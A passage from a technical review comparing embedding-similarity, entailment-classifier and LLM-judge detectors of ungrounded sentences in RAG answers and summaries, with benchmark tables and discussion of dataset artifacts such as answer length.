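One detector was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained to classify sentences as grounded or ungrounded from five features: the share of the sentence's words found in the source, two measures of how unusual its words and word pairs are compared with the source, the highest embedding cosine with any source sentence, and the highest relevance score from a search reranker. The researchers also fine-tuned DeBERTa to classify each sentence, with the sentence and source as joint input. The table gives AUROCs for these two detectors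 and some ready-made ones.

| Detector | Sustainability | Credit policy | Reworded news sentences (MRPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on similarity features | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.760 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.937 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.728 |
| AlignScore, large version | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as judge | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.659 |

The random forest did as well as fine-tuned DeBERTa, a more complex detector, on the bank's responses. It did slightly better on sustainability documents, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. These results don't show that cosine similarity alone would work, because Poey and colleagues did not test the features separately and the reranker is a cross-encoder rather than a similarity metric.

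The last column comes from a public dataset of sentence pairs that often have similar wording, labeled by whether they mean the same thing. DeBERTa was 18 points ahead of the random forest on this dataset. Both detectors had trained on examples from it, so unfamiliarity with the data can't explain the gap. The bank's ungrounded responses probably differed from their sources in more obvious ways. In one example, the system failed to find the answer in the retrieved documents and produced a statement that did not fit them.

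The bank uses both detectors. DeBERTa processed about 19 sentences per second on one graphics processor, compared with two for the random forest, so the bank uses DeBERTa to check answers as the system generates them. The random forest runs on batches of answers, where it can reuse the embedding and reranking services that the search system already needs.

### Customer conversations

In customer service, the source is often a conversation in which people imply things or change the subject. *FECT* (2025), a study of call-centre transcripts, gives the example of a language model asked why a customer had called. The recording contained only a voicemail, but the model answered that the call was about "the management system".

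To check short summaries, the same study has a language model break each one into separate claims. "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" becomes four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. A similarity metric can easily miss an error in the fourth claim. A customer might mention a slow delivery and then complain angrily about a bill. The transcript would contain all the relevant words, but the summary would give the wrong reason for the complaint.

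Pleasantries such as "I'm happy to help" can cause false alarms in customer service, as small talk does in other dialogue. If three of the ten sentences in a correct reply are pleasantries, a detector that checks every sentence could flag all three, even if it judges the other seven correctly.

Developers have tried several ways to prevent such false alarms. *HalluciNot* (2025), on detection for businesses, puts harmless statements, such as a model's remarks about itself, in a separate category. *HalluDetect* (2025), designed for legal chatbots, has a language model rate the severity of each suspected error and reports only the serious ones. This can also avoid flagging reasonable inferences, but the result then depends on a judgement about how harmful a sentence is as well as whether the source supports it.

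*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a judge model that learns from its false alarms. When the judge flags a reply, a person checks it, and wrongly flagged replies become difficult training examples of acceptable text. When the judge accepts a reply, other language models check the verdict, and the developers discard the example if the models disagree. Using models for this second check saves human effort, but an ungrounded reply that all the models accept would enter the training data as grounded.

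No published study seems to compare embedding cosine with an entailment classifier on the same labelled customer-service replies. The bank study is the closest substitute, but its responses concern formal documents, so its results may not apply to conversations with small talk, implied meanings and several speakers.

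## How the kind of error in the test data changes the ranking

Which detector ranks first can depend on the kind of error in the test set. An ungrounded answer can stray far from its source, or it can stay on topic and change a single fact, and test sets contain these errors in very different proportions. The ranking can also depend on clues unrelated to the source, which some test sets contain, such as a difference in length between correct and false answers.

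### Errors that leave the source behind

Machine translation systems sometimes make an extreme error called a detached hallucination, a fluent sentence that has almost nothing to do with the source sentence. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, found that similarity between cross-lingual embeddings catches such translations well. These embeddings place sentences with the same meaning close together, even in different languages.

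Another reason cosine similarity suits translation is that a good translation, unlike a good summary, should mean the same as its source. Each text should therefore support the other, so a symmetric score loses little by ignoring the direction of support.

Sinha's artificial errors, which were answers to other questions, are about as easy to detect. Sinha combined cosine similarity, entailment and token matching, with a cut-off meant to catch about 95% of errors. This combination did much worse on three other kinds of error.

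| Test data | Ungrounded answers | Grounded answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers to other questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 that contain errors | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Errors that models made while using retrieved text | 88% |
| HaluEval | False answers that ChatGPT wrote on request | 100% |

The RAGTruth figure comes from only 65 grounded answers, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 77% and 95%. Sinha describes the errors in the first row as synthetic and the others as real. "Real" is a fair description of the errors in RAGTruth and WikiBio, but ChatGPT was instructed to write HaluEval's false answers, so those errors are plausible but did not occur naturally.

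### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers

Results on HaluEval seem to conflict, and much of the explanation lies in how its developers made it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, describe these steps for the question-answering part:

1. Take a question, a source passage and the correct answer from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers are usually a few words long.
2. Give all three to ChatGPT and ask for an answer that sounds plausible but is factually wrong. The false answer may contradict the source, misread the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that the source does not support.
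3. Collect two false answers, one from a single long instruction and one from instructions spread over a conversation.
4. Ask ChatGPT to choose the more plausible of the two.

In one example, the source places a road called the Midland Trail along U.S. Highway 60. The correct answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". The researchers used similar procedures for dialogue replies and news summaries, and produced 10,000 false texts for each of the three tasks.

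This procedure should produce hard cases, and ChatGPT itself recognized false answers poorly. On question answering, its accuracy was 63% without the source passage and 77% after the researchers supplied relevant facts from Wikipedia. But some of the labels may not measure grounding, because HaluEval counts an answer that is too general as a hallucination even if it follows from the source. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of the false texts depends on how well ChatGPT followed a complicated instruction.

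### Length and form as clues

The instruction also limited each false answer to about five words more than the correct one, but adding five words to a one-word answer makes it six times as long. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's internal states, reports that choosing the shortest answer is right 95.9% of the time on HaluEval, and excludes the dataset from its tests for this reason.

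Other datasets have similar gaps. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analysed 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. The answers in each pair share a question and source. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Many of the faithful answers were short extracts from the filing, while no hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words.

Answer length can help identify errors even when nobody asked the model for false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on answers that two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave to ordinary factual questions. Rules based on the average length of a model's answers, or on how much the length varied, often matched or beat sophisticated detectors. The labels concerned correctness rather than grounding, and these detectors measured a model's uncertainty rather than an answer's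 similarity to a source. Still, a grounding detector that responds to length could get some of its accuracy from length alone.

The paper also shows that labeling answers by their similarity to a reference can inflate a detector's score. Many studies count an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer is below 0.3. On Mistral's answers to Google search questions, one detector had an AUROC of 0.925 with such labels but 0.678 with labels from an LLM judge. A long correct answer gets a low ROUGE-L score when the reference is only two words, so these labels partly reflect length, which makes a detector that tracks length look better than it is.

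On HaluEval, a false answer can be more similar to the source than a correct one because of its length and form. For example, if the source is "The trial enrolled 400 adults with migraine" and the question is how many adults took part, a typical correct answer would be "400", and a typical false one would be "The trial enrolled 500 adults", which shares more words with the source.

| Answer | Unigram precision | ROUGE-L F1 |
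|---|---|---|
| 400 (correct) | 1/1 = 1.00 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| The trial enrolled 500 adults (false) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

ROUGE-L F1 is much higher for the false answer because the correct answer covers so little of the source. ROUGE-L precision ranks the two correctly. Embedding cosine similarity would probably also favor the false answer, since the correct answer is a bare number and contains no words about trials or migraine.

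### Treating high similarity as suspicious

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested detectors that run on an ordinary laptop. For each of HaluEval's three tasks, they drew 3,000 examples, about half of them false, and used 1,000 to set cut-offs and 2,000 to measure performance. They compared each text with its source using ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the cosine similarity of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings. They also tested an entailment classifier, a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI, FEVER and ANLI, and used one minus P(entailment) as its suspicion score.

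HaluEval's false texts tend to overlap more with the source than the faithful ones do, so the original AUROCs were computed with high similarity as a sign of hallucination. The table converts them to match the usual assumption that low similarity is a sign of hallucination.

| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, high is suspicious | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
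| ROUGE-L, low is suspicious | 0.183 | 0.388 | 0.437 |
| BERTScore, high is suspicious | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| BERTScore, low is suspicious | 0.179 | 0.363 | 0.531 |
| Cosine, high is suspicious | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| Cosine, low is suspicious | 0.264 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Cosine (high is suspicious) and entailment | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

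BERTScore and ROUGE-L slightly outperform the entailment classifier on question answering, but only if high similarity to the source is treated as a sign that a sentence is ungrounded, which makes no sense as a test of grounding. A developer who used them in the normal way would do far worse than chance. The direction of the relationship also differs between datasets of the same kind. In BEGIN, the dialogue dataset on which token F1 did well, the ungrounded replies shared fewer words with the source.

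The same problem affects the combined detector, which Faujdar and Kadvani recommend for question answering and dialogue. Its lead over the next best detector is statistically clear on both tasks. But it rates an answer as more suspect when the answer resembles its source, so it would be more likely to accept Sinha's swapped-in answers than an answer that quotes the right passage. Cosine similarity made up 60% of the combined score's weight in question answering and 10% in dialogue. The gain on question answering therefore depends heavily on a pattern in HaluEval that may not exist elsewhere.

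The entailment classifier also has trouble with the form of the answers. On question answering, it wrongly flagged correct answers such as "Queen Margrethe II" and "two", and accepted fluent false ones such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". A bare name or number is not a complete statement, so it is unclear what the source would have to entail. The classifier received the question along with the source, but it still judged only the short answer. Rewriting the question and answer as one sentence would probably prevent some of these false alarms, and would also remove much of the difference in length.

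On summaries, every detector was close to chance. BERTScore reached an F1 of 0.658 only because it flagged 99% of the false summaries and nearly all of the faithful ones. The entailment classifier did poorly partly because it received only the first 800 characters of each article, while the median article had 3,458. Allowing 1,600 characters raised its AUROC from 0.567 to 0.629. Applying SummaC's simpler rule to chunks of the article raised it to 0.683 but took about twenty times as many runs of the classifier. The near-chance ranking on summaries therefore reflects how much of the source each detector received more than it reflects a difference between similarity and entailment.

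*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) also found that similarity scores performed worse than chance. The study used 5,000 answers that Llama-2-7B gave to SQuAD v2 questions, labelled by another language model. The best cosine score had an AUROC of 0.411 and token F1 had 0.422. SQuAD v2 includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage, where the right response is to decline. A refusal such as "the passage does not state this" has little in common with any passage or reference answer, so a similarity metric would tend to flag it as ungrounded. This may explain part of the result, though the researchers did not test it.

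### False alarms at different levels of recall

Faujdar and Kadvani's results may explain why Sinha's combined score did badly on HaluEval. That score treated low similarity to the source as suspicious, which is why it caught the swapped-in answers easily. On HaluEval, the cosine similarity would then tend to make hallucinated answers look less suspicious than faithful ones, cancelling some of the useful information from entailment. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the averages Sinha reports for faithful and hallucinated answers imply an AUROC of only about 0.56 for the combined score. The entailment models had an AUROC of 0.81.

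Sinha also tested individual detectors on HaluEval.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | About 95% | 100% |
| Single entailment classifier | About 95% | 100% |
| Several entailment classifiers combined | About 95% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% |

Cosine similarity and a single entailment classifier are useless on this data for someone who needs to catch 95% of hallucinations. Combining entailment classifiers removes almost half of the false alarms, so methods based on meaning do not all fail in the same way. These results support a narrower claim than Sinha's conclusion that embedding similarity and entailment are not enough to detect plausible hallucinations, while a language model can do so by reasoning.

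The judge's false-alarm rate is also hard to compare with the others because the judge missed a third of the hallucinations. If the scores of faithful and hallucinated answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would wrongly flag about 66% of faithful answers at 95% recall, but only about 21% at 67% recall. Under the same assumption, a judge with 7% false alarms at 67% recall would wrongly flag about 39% of faithful answers if users could make it strict enough to reach 95% recall. The judge would still be better, but by much less than a comparison of 7% with 100% suggests.

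The single entailment classifier did worse at 95% recall than this calculation predicts, presumably because it gave a few hallucinations a very high probability of entailment. A user who can accept 80% recall might find the classifier useful.

### Comparing answers with questions

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports much better results for the cosine on HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.941 against 0.748 for an entailment classifier. But these scores compare the answer with the question instead of the source, because Marín wanted to know what a detector could do when no source is available. Such a score measures whether an answer looks like a suitable reply, so it can't show whether a source supports the answer.

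| Study | Texts compared | Measure | Cosine | Entailment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha | Answer and source | False positive rate at about 95% recall | 100% | 100% |
| Faujdar and Kadvani | Answer and source | AUROC, with high cosine as suspicious | 0.736 | 0.795 |
| Marín | Answer and question | AUROC | 0.941 | 0.748 |

These differences explain most of the apparent conflict. A detector can have a decent AUROC and still flag every faithful answer at 95% recall. An answer's similarity to the question can also differ from its similarity to the source.

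One remaining conflict comes from Marín, who took 500 pairs of correct and false HaluEval answers and measured how often the correct one had the higher cosine similarity with the question. The rate was between 88% and 97% for four encoders. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the correct answer's cosine was higher by 0.41 on average. This is surprising because a false answer that repeats the question's wording should be closer to the question than a correct answer that is only a name.

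Another of Marín's measures makes the result harder to explain. The semantic grounding index divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source:

SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

A value above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. With the same encoder, correct answers averaged 1.19 and false ones 0.91. If the false answers are further from the question than the correct ones, they must also be further from the source. Faujdar and Kadvani found instead that, with that encoder, a higher cosine with the source was a sign of a false answer.

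An accidental swap of the correct and false answers in Marín's comparison of pairs would reconcile all of these findings, but so might another difference in how the two studies prepared the data. In either case, the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart on HaluEval. It is less certain which kind is closer to the question, and a detector can't label the answers correctly without that information.

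### False answers written by a person

Marín also built a dataset without HaluEval's difference in length. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, in fields such as medicine, finance and programming, and made up whatever they did not know. Marín paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length, averaging 57 and 56 words respectively. The table shows how often each method preferred the correct answer, where guessing would give 50%.

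| False answers | Cosine with the question, four encoders | Entailment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, by ChatGPT | 88–97% | – |
| Same 212 questions, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–76% | – |
| Same 212 questions, by a person | 69–78% | 57.5% |

The cosine still did better than guessing, but much worse than on HaluEval. Claude's false answers were about as hard to detect as the person's, so differences in length and form seem a more likely cause of the problem with HaluEval than the use of a language model alone to write its errors. One English speaker wrote all the human false answers, so another writer's mistakes might be easier or harder to detect.

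Detection depended heavily on the type of mistake. A wrong answer about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins, which brings in vocabulary from another part of biology. A wrong answer about what the database command GROUP BY does might still mention tables, clauses and queries. Detection was 88% in fields that rely more on general factual knowledge, but 57%, close to guessing, in fields such as programming, where explanations tend to follow a fixed template.

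The entailment classifier's 57.5% is weak evidence of how well it detects ungrounded sentences. A question normally makes no claim, so it can't entail an answer, and the classifier had no source that could contradict a false answer. The result does show that the classifier works poorly without a source.

Both methods fell below chance on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions and test truth rather than grounding. The cosine between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365, and the entailment classifier had 0.311. TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more cautious, while the false ones are short and confident, which is the reverse of the length pattern in HaluEval. Marín suggests that the entailment classifier favours confident statements. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to differences in writing style.

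### A signal that reverses between models

The errors in a dataset also depend on which models wrote the answers. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined 5,767 answers from six models in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The method turns embedding cosines into a graph:

1. Represent the question, each retrieved passage and each answer sentence of more than ten tokens as a node.
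2. Connect a passage to the question, to an answer sentence or to another passage if their cosine is at least 0.4.
3. Compute the share of answer sentences connected to at least one passage, the average share of passages connected to each sentence, and the share of sentences reachable from the question.
4. Combine these into one score, with a penalty for answer sentences that have no connections.

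Grounded answers scored higher than ungrounded ones, as they should, for the three Llama-2 models, but slightly lower for Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Shen, weaker models stray from the passages when they make errors, whereas stronger models insert unsupported claims into text that closely follows the passages. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning under laptop keys included a step that the passages did not support, but it still got the highest score because its wording was so close to theirs.

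This explanation fits what is known about embeddings, but the reversal is fragile. The table shows the average score of grounded answers minus the average score of ungrounded answers at four cut-offs for connecting two nodes.

| Model | Ungrounded answers | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.002 | +0.016 | +0.031 | +0.037 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.008 | +0.029 | +0.074 | +0.092 |
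| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | −0.022 | +0.007 | +0.027 | +0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.036 | −0.010 | +0.025 | +0.094 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.046 | −0.008 | +0.048 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.057 | −0.038 | −0.023 | +0.019 |

At a cosine cut-off of 0.6, grounded answers score higher for all six models, as expected. Shen prefers 0.4 because it is the only cut-off at which the difference is in one direction for all the Llama models and in the opposite direction for all the others, but this assumes that the split is real. A simpler explanation is that a cosine of 0.4 shows only that two texts share a topic, which is true of most answers from a strong model, good or bad, while a stricter cut-off requires a closer match.

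The samples for the strongest models are also small. The test set has 146 answers from GPT-4 and 141 from GPT-3.5, so the overall error rates imply only about 6 and 11 ungrounded answers. A few unusual answers could produce the reversal.

Even where the direction was right, the score was weak, with an AUROC of 0.524 within the Llama family and 0.509 within the other group. Shen raised the overall AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669 by reversing the score for GPT and Mistral answers. Since the score barely separates answers within either group, most of that gain must come from separating the two groups, which have very different error rates. A developer checking one model's answers would not benefit from the reversal.

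RAGTruth's models date from 2023. If Shen is right about how errors change as models improve, newer systems will mostly make errors that stay close to the source, so test sets built from older models will make similarity metrics look better than they are on current systems.

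## Where entailment classifiers fail and which checkers do better

Word overlap can mislead entailment classifiers as well as similarity metrics. If the hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are usually labeled as entailed in the training pairs, a classifier can learn to look for shared words instead of comparing meanings.

### Overlap as a learned shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to check whether classifiers had learned three shortcuts of this kind. They filled templates with nouns and verbs to make 10,000 sentence pairs for each shortcut. The shortcut gives the right label for half of the pairs and the wrong label for the rest. The table shows examples of the pairs it gets wrong, with the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on MNLI.

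| Shortcut: accept any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis, not entailed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | 16% |
| A run of consecutive words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | 16% |

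BERT labelled 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs correctly and accepted 95% to 99% of the entailed hypotheses in HANS. But it also accepted most of the hypotheses that were not entailed, so its accuracy on those was far below the 50% expected from guessing. It got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

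The last shortcut in the table matters for grounding because sources often contain conditions. An article may say that doctors will prescribe a drug more widely if it reduces nausea, and a summary may turn this into "The drug reduces nausea".

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the first shortcut and only 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise alone, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a classifier can get them right by treating negation as a special case. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%, but the new pairs came from the same templates as the test. They also tested the retrained model on another team's comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. The extra training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from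 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

These results are out of date for newer classifiers, which developers have also trained on harder pairs such as those in ANLI. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) tested a DeBERTa-large classifier of this kind on PAWS, where swapped words usually change the meaning, and measured an AUROC of 0.878. PAWS doesn't test conditions, though, so this result is little evidence about the other two shortcuts.

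### Guessing the label without the source

A classifier can also learn to ignore the source. On the captions of Bowman and colleagues, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the right label about twice as often as guessing would. For example, people often write a contradiction by adding "not", so a classifier may learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. It could then flag "The drug did not reduce nausea" even if the source contains that exact sentence.

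VitaminC's paired sources prevent a classifier from learning to judge a sentence by its wording alone, but most training data lack such pairs. A developer can test for this problem by replacing each source with an unrelated one. If the scores barely change, the classifier is ignoring the source.

### Acceptable sentences that the classifier calls neutral

Many of the remaining errors are false alarms. Steen and colleagues found about 2,700 faithful texts in the TRUE benchmark that their unmodified classifier gave an entailment probability near zero. It labelled almost all of them neutral, not contradictory. The table gives four likely causes. The first three examples are invented, and the last comes from a dialogue dataset in TRUE.

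| Cause | What the classifier receives as the source | Sentence a reader would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible inference | The ferry sank minutes after leaving Dover | The ferry sank close to the English coast |
| Arithmetic | Half of the 400 adults received the drug | Two hundred adults received the drug |
| Pronoun without its referent | It did not reduce nausea | The drug did not reduce nausea |
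| Small talk | American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes | Yes, I love American pancakes, they are like Scotch pancakes |

People disagree about how much inference to allow. *FaithBench* labels information missing from the passage "benign" if common sense or general knowledge supports it, and "questionable" if readers might disagree about whether it is an error. A benign addition was the worst error in 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted text, but fell to 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable cases. A classifier can't settle how much inference to allow, because that depends on what the user wants.

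A strict rule that every number in a sentence must appear in the source can reject correct arithmetic, as it would here, because "two hundred" does not appear in the source above. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) test a number-comparison rule as part of a fact-checking system that they sell. On 29,320 claims, the rule wrongly rejected 107 supported claims (0.47% of all supported claims) and caught 29 unsupported ones (0.45% of all unsupported claims), so it seems to have done about as much harm as good.

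The pronoun problem arises when a system splits the source into single sentences. "It" could refer to the drug or to a placebo, so "neutral" is a reasonable label for the sentence alone. A classifier may also miss an error by accepting a claim about the wrong person when the supporting sentence contains only "he". Some passages in *FaithBench* make this mistake easy because they combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Using larger pieces of the source helps if the classifier can handle them.

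### Adapting the classifier to the task

Steen and colleagues dealt with small talk by changing the training data. They wrote a list of ten phrases that should not affect the verdict, added a random one to each ANLI example and kept the original label. Further training on these examples teaches the classifier to ignore such phrases. They made two other changes:

- The score is P(entailment) − P(contradiction), as Chen and Eger had proposed for other evaluation tasks. A neutral text scores near 0 and a contradiction near −1.
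- The classifier runs 15 times with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the system averages the results.

The table compares the adapted classifier with the unmodified one and the 11-billion-parameter classifier from TRUE. The average covers nine datasets, including the three dialogue sets shown.

| AUROC | Parameters | DialFact | Q² | BEGIN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
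| DeBERTa, unmodified | 350 million | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.798 |
| DeBERTa, adapted, one run | 350 million | 0.918 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTa, adapted, 15 runs | 350 million | 0.925 | 0.894 | 0.793 | 0.832 |
| T5, trained on ANLI | 11 billion | 0.777 | 0.727 | 0.826 | 0.815 |

On average, the adapted model beats one about thirty times its size, though the larger model is better on most of the summary datasets. Using 15 runs instead of one adds only half a point, so a single run is a more efficient use of computation.

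Much of the gain on DialFact came from using the contradiction score, which raised AUROC by 0.091 on its own, compared with 0.033 for the added phrases. Most of the faithful texts that the classifier rejected were labeled neutral, so ranking contradictions as more suspect than neutral texts removes many mistakes. But this doesn't help separate harmless small talk from an unsupported addition, because the classifier may label both neutral.

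The training also didn't completely remove the bias against personal remarks. On the Q² dialogues, the word "I" had a correlation of −0.32 with the unmodified classifier's scores and −0.19 with the adapted one's, but almost none (−0.03) with human verdicts. A classifier that has learned to ignore personal remarks might also make the opposite mistake and ignore a factual claim phrased as one, such as "I find it also cures nausea".

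### One wrong detail in a long text

A long text can be almost entirely supported and still contain a serious error. In one RAGTruth answer, three statements about quartiles closely follow the source, but the last one has the third quartile splitting off the "highest 75%" of the data instead of the lowest 75%. A classifier that judges the whole answer at once may accept it because most of it is right.

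Splitting the text into separate claims isolates the error. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the same detectors on whole summaries and on claims that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracted from them. They used four datasets, including *FaithBench* without its benign and questionable cases. HHEM is a small detector from Vectara, the company behind *FaithBench*. The table gives balanced accuracy.

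| Detector | FaithBench, whole | FaithBench, claims | Four datasets, whole | Four datasets, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large | 50.3% | 62.8% | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 55.0% | 61.6% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion version | 55.7% | 60.1% | 73.5% | 71.2% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped the three small detectors on average but slightly hurt the largest one, which was already better on whole summaries. The gains on *FaithBench* are larger, although HHEM's gain may be exaggerated because its predictions on whole summaries helped select the hard cases. Splitting also takes a lot of compute, since the model that extracted the claims is far larger than any of these detectors.

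Splitting claims into parts also causes more false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson's system checks each part of a claim with two commercial models and usually consults a third. On 558 news summaries, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while one of the commercial models, working alone on whole summaries, caught 21. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the system accepted 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for that model. In many of its mistakes there, it wrongly rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial missing detail. Splitting can't account for all of these differences, because the system also combines several models' verdicts.

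### Errors made by newer models

*FaithBench* tests hard cases with summaries written by ten models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its developers ran five detectors on the summaries and kept the passages where they disagreed on at least seven of the ten. Human annotators then labelled the summaries.

All the detectors performed close to chance. Balanced accuracy was 50.6% for TRUE's entailment classifier, 55.0% for the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck and 57.7% for GPT-4-Turbo, the best detector.

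The way the developers chose the summaries partly explains this result. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it must be 60% or 40%, however good they are elsewhere. But MiniCheck and GPT-4-Turbo, which were not among the five, also did poorly, so the summaries are hard for other detectors too. The scores still don't measure how often a detector would fail on ordinary summaries.

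Tamber and colleagues got much better results with FaithJudge, a prompt that shows an LLM judge nine other summaries of the same article with their human annotations. The balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini was 84.0% with these examples and 68.8% without them. FaithJudge is useful for comparing models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't check answers about a new document because there are no annotated examples for it.

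Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, covered more models but older kinds of error. They applied several metrics to the output of 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. However, they measured agreement with human labels on existing answers from BEGIN and HaluEval, so the results don't show how accurate the metrics were on the 37 models' output.

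An entailment classifier trained on dialogue had a weighted F1 between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three parts of BEGIN. On HaluEval, it scored 0.49 for dialogue and 0.53 for question answering, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 scored between 0.66 and 0.84 across all five sets. The classifier's success therefore depended on the kind of error, even within dialogue. BERTScore and the other continuous metrics can't be ranked against the classifier or GPT-4, because Kulkarni and colleagues scored them with a different measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. The chance level for that measure is the share of positive examples, which differs between datasets, and not the fixed 0.50 they give.

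The choice of metric also affected which models looked better. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low BERTScores but high scores from GPT-4 and the entailment classifier.

Hobbs and Hinson cite error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on Vectara's summary leaderboard in October 2026. A version of HHEM, not human annotators, produced these rates, so they include the detector's own mistakes.

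### Entailment and its alternatives on the same sentences

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, compared several kinds of detector on individual sentences from RAGTruth, from TofuEval's meeting summaries and from RAGBench, a set of question-answering data. One of them needs no training on grounding. It uses an ordinary language model to measure how much more probable a sentence becomes when the source is available:

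gap = (1/n) Σ [log p(word | source, earlier words) − log p(word | earlier words)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the source and 0.1 without it, it contributes log 6, or 1.79. A token that is equally likely either way contributes nothing. A low average suggests that the sentence did not come from the source.

The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each detector. Bouke estimated computation from the number of model runs, text length and model size. The last column gives each detector's computation relative to the LLM judge's, where Bouke reports a figure.

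| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa entailment classifier | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 | – |
| Likelihood gap, 1.5-billion model | 0.717 | – | – | 1/47 |
| Likelihood gap, 14-billion model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 | – |
| Gap and related features, trained | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 | 7/8 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 | – |
| MiniCheck, full source | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 | 1/28 |
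| LLM judge, 14-billion model | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 | 1 |

The LLM judge was the most accurate on all three datasets. MiniCheck came close on RAGTruth at a small fraction of the cost, but was nine points behind on the meeting summaries. The likelihood gap needed no labelled data and did about as well as the entailment classifier.

Entailment training alone was therefore not enough to match the checkers trained for grounding. Splitting the source into separate chunks also lowered MiniCheck's AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.831 to 0.792. Every detector was weak on RAGBench, perhaps partly because the length limit truncated the text in 23% of cases.

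The trained version of the likelihood gap, which adds sentence length and perplexity, detected conflicts (0.777) about as well as baseless additions (0.770), even though a source that mentions nausea also makes a false sentence about nausea more probable. The gap can also make a grounded sentence look unsupported if the language model already gives it a high probability without the source, because adding the source then raises that probability only slightly.

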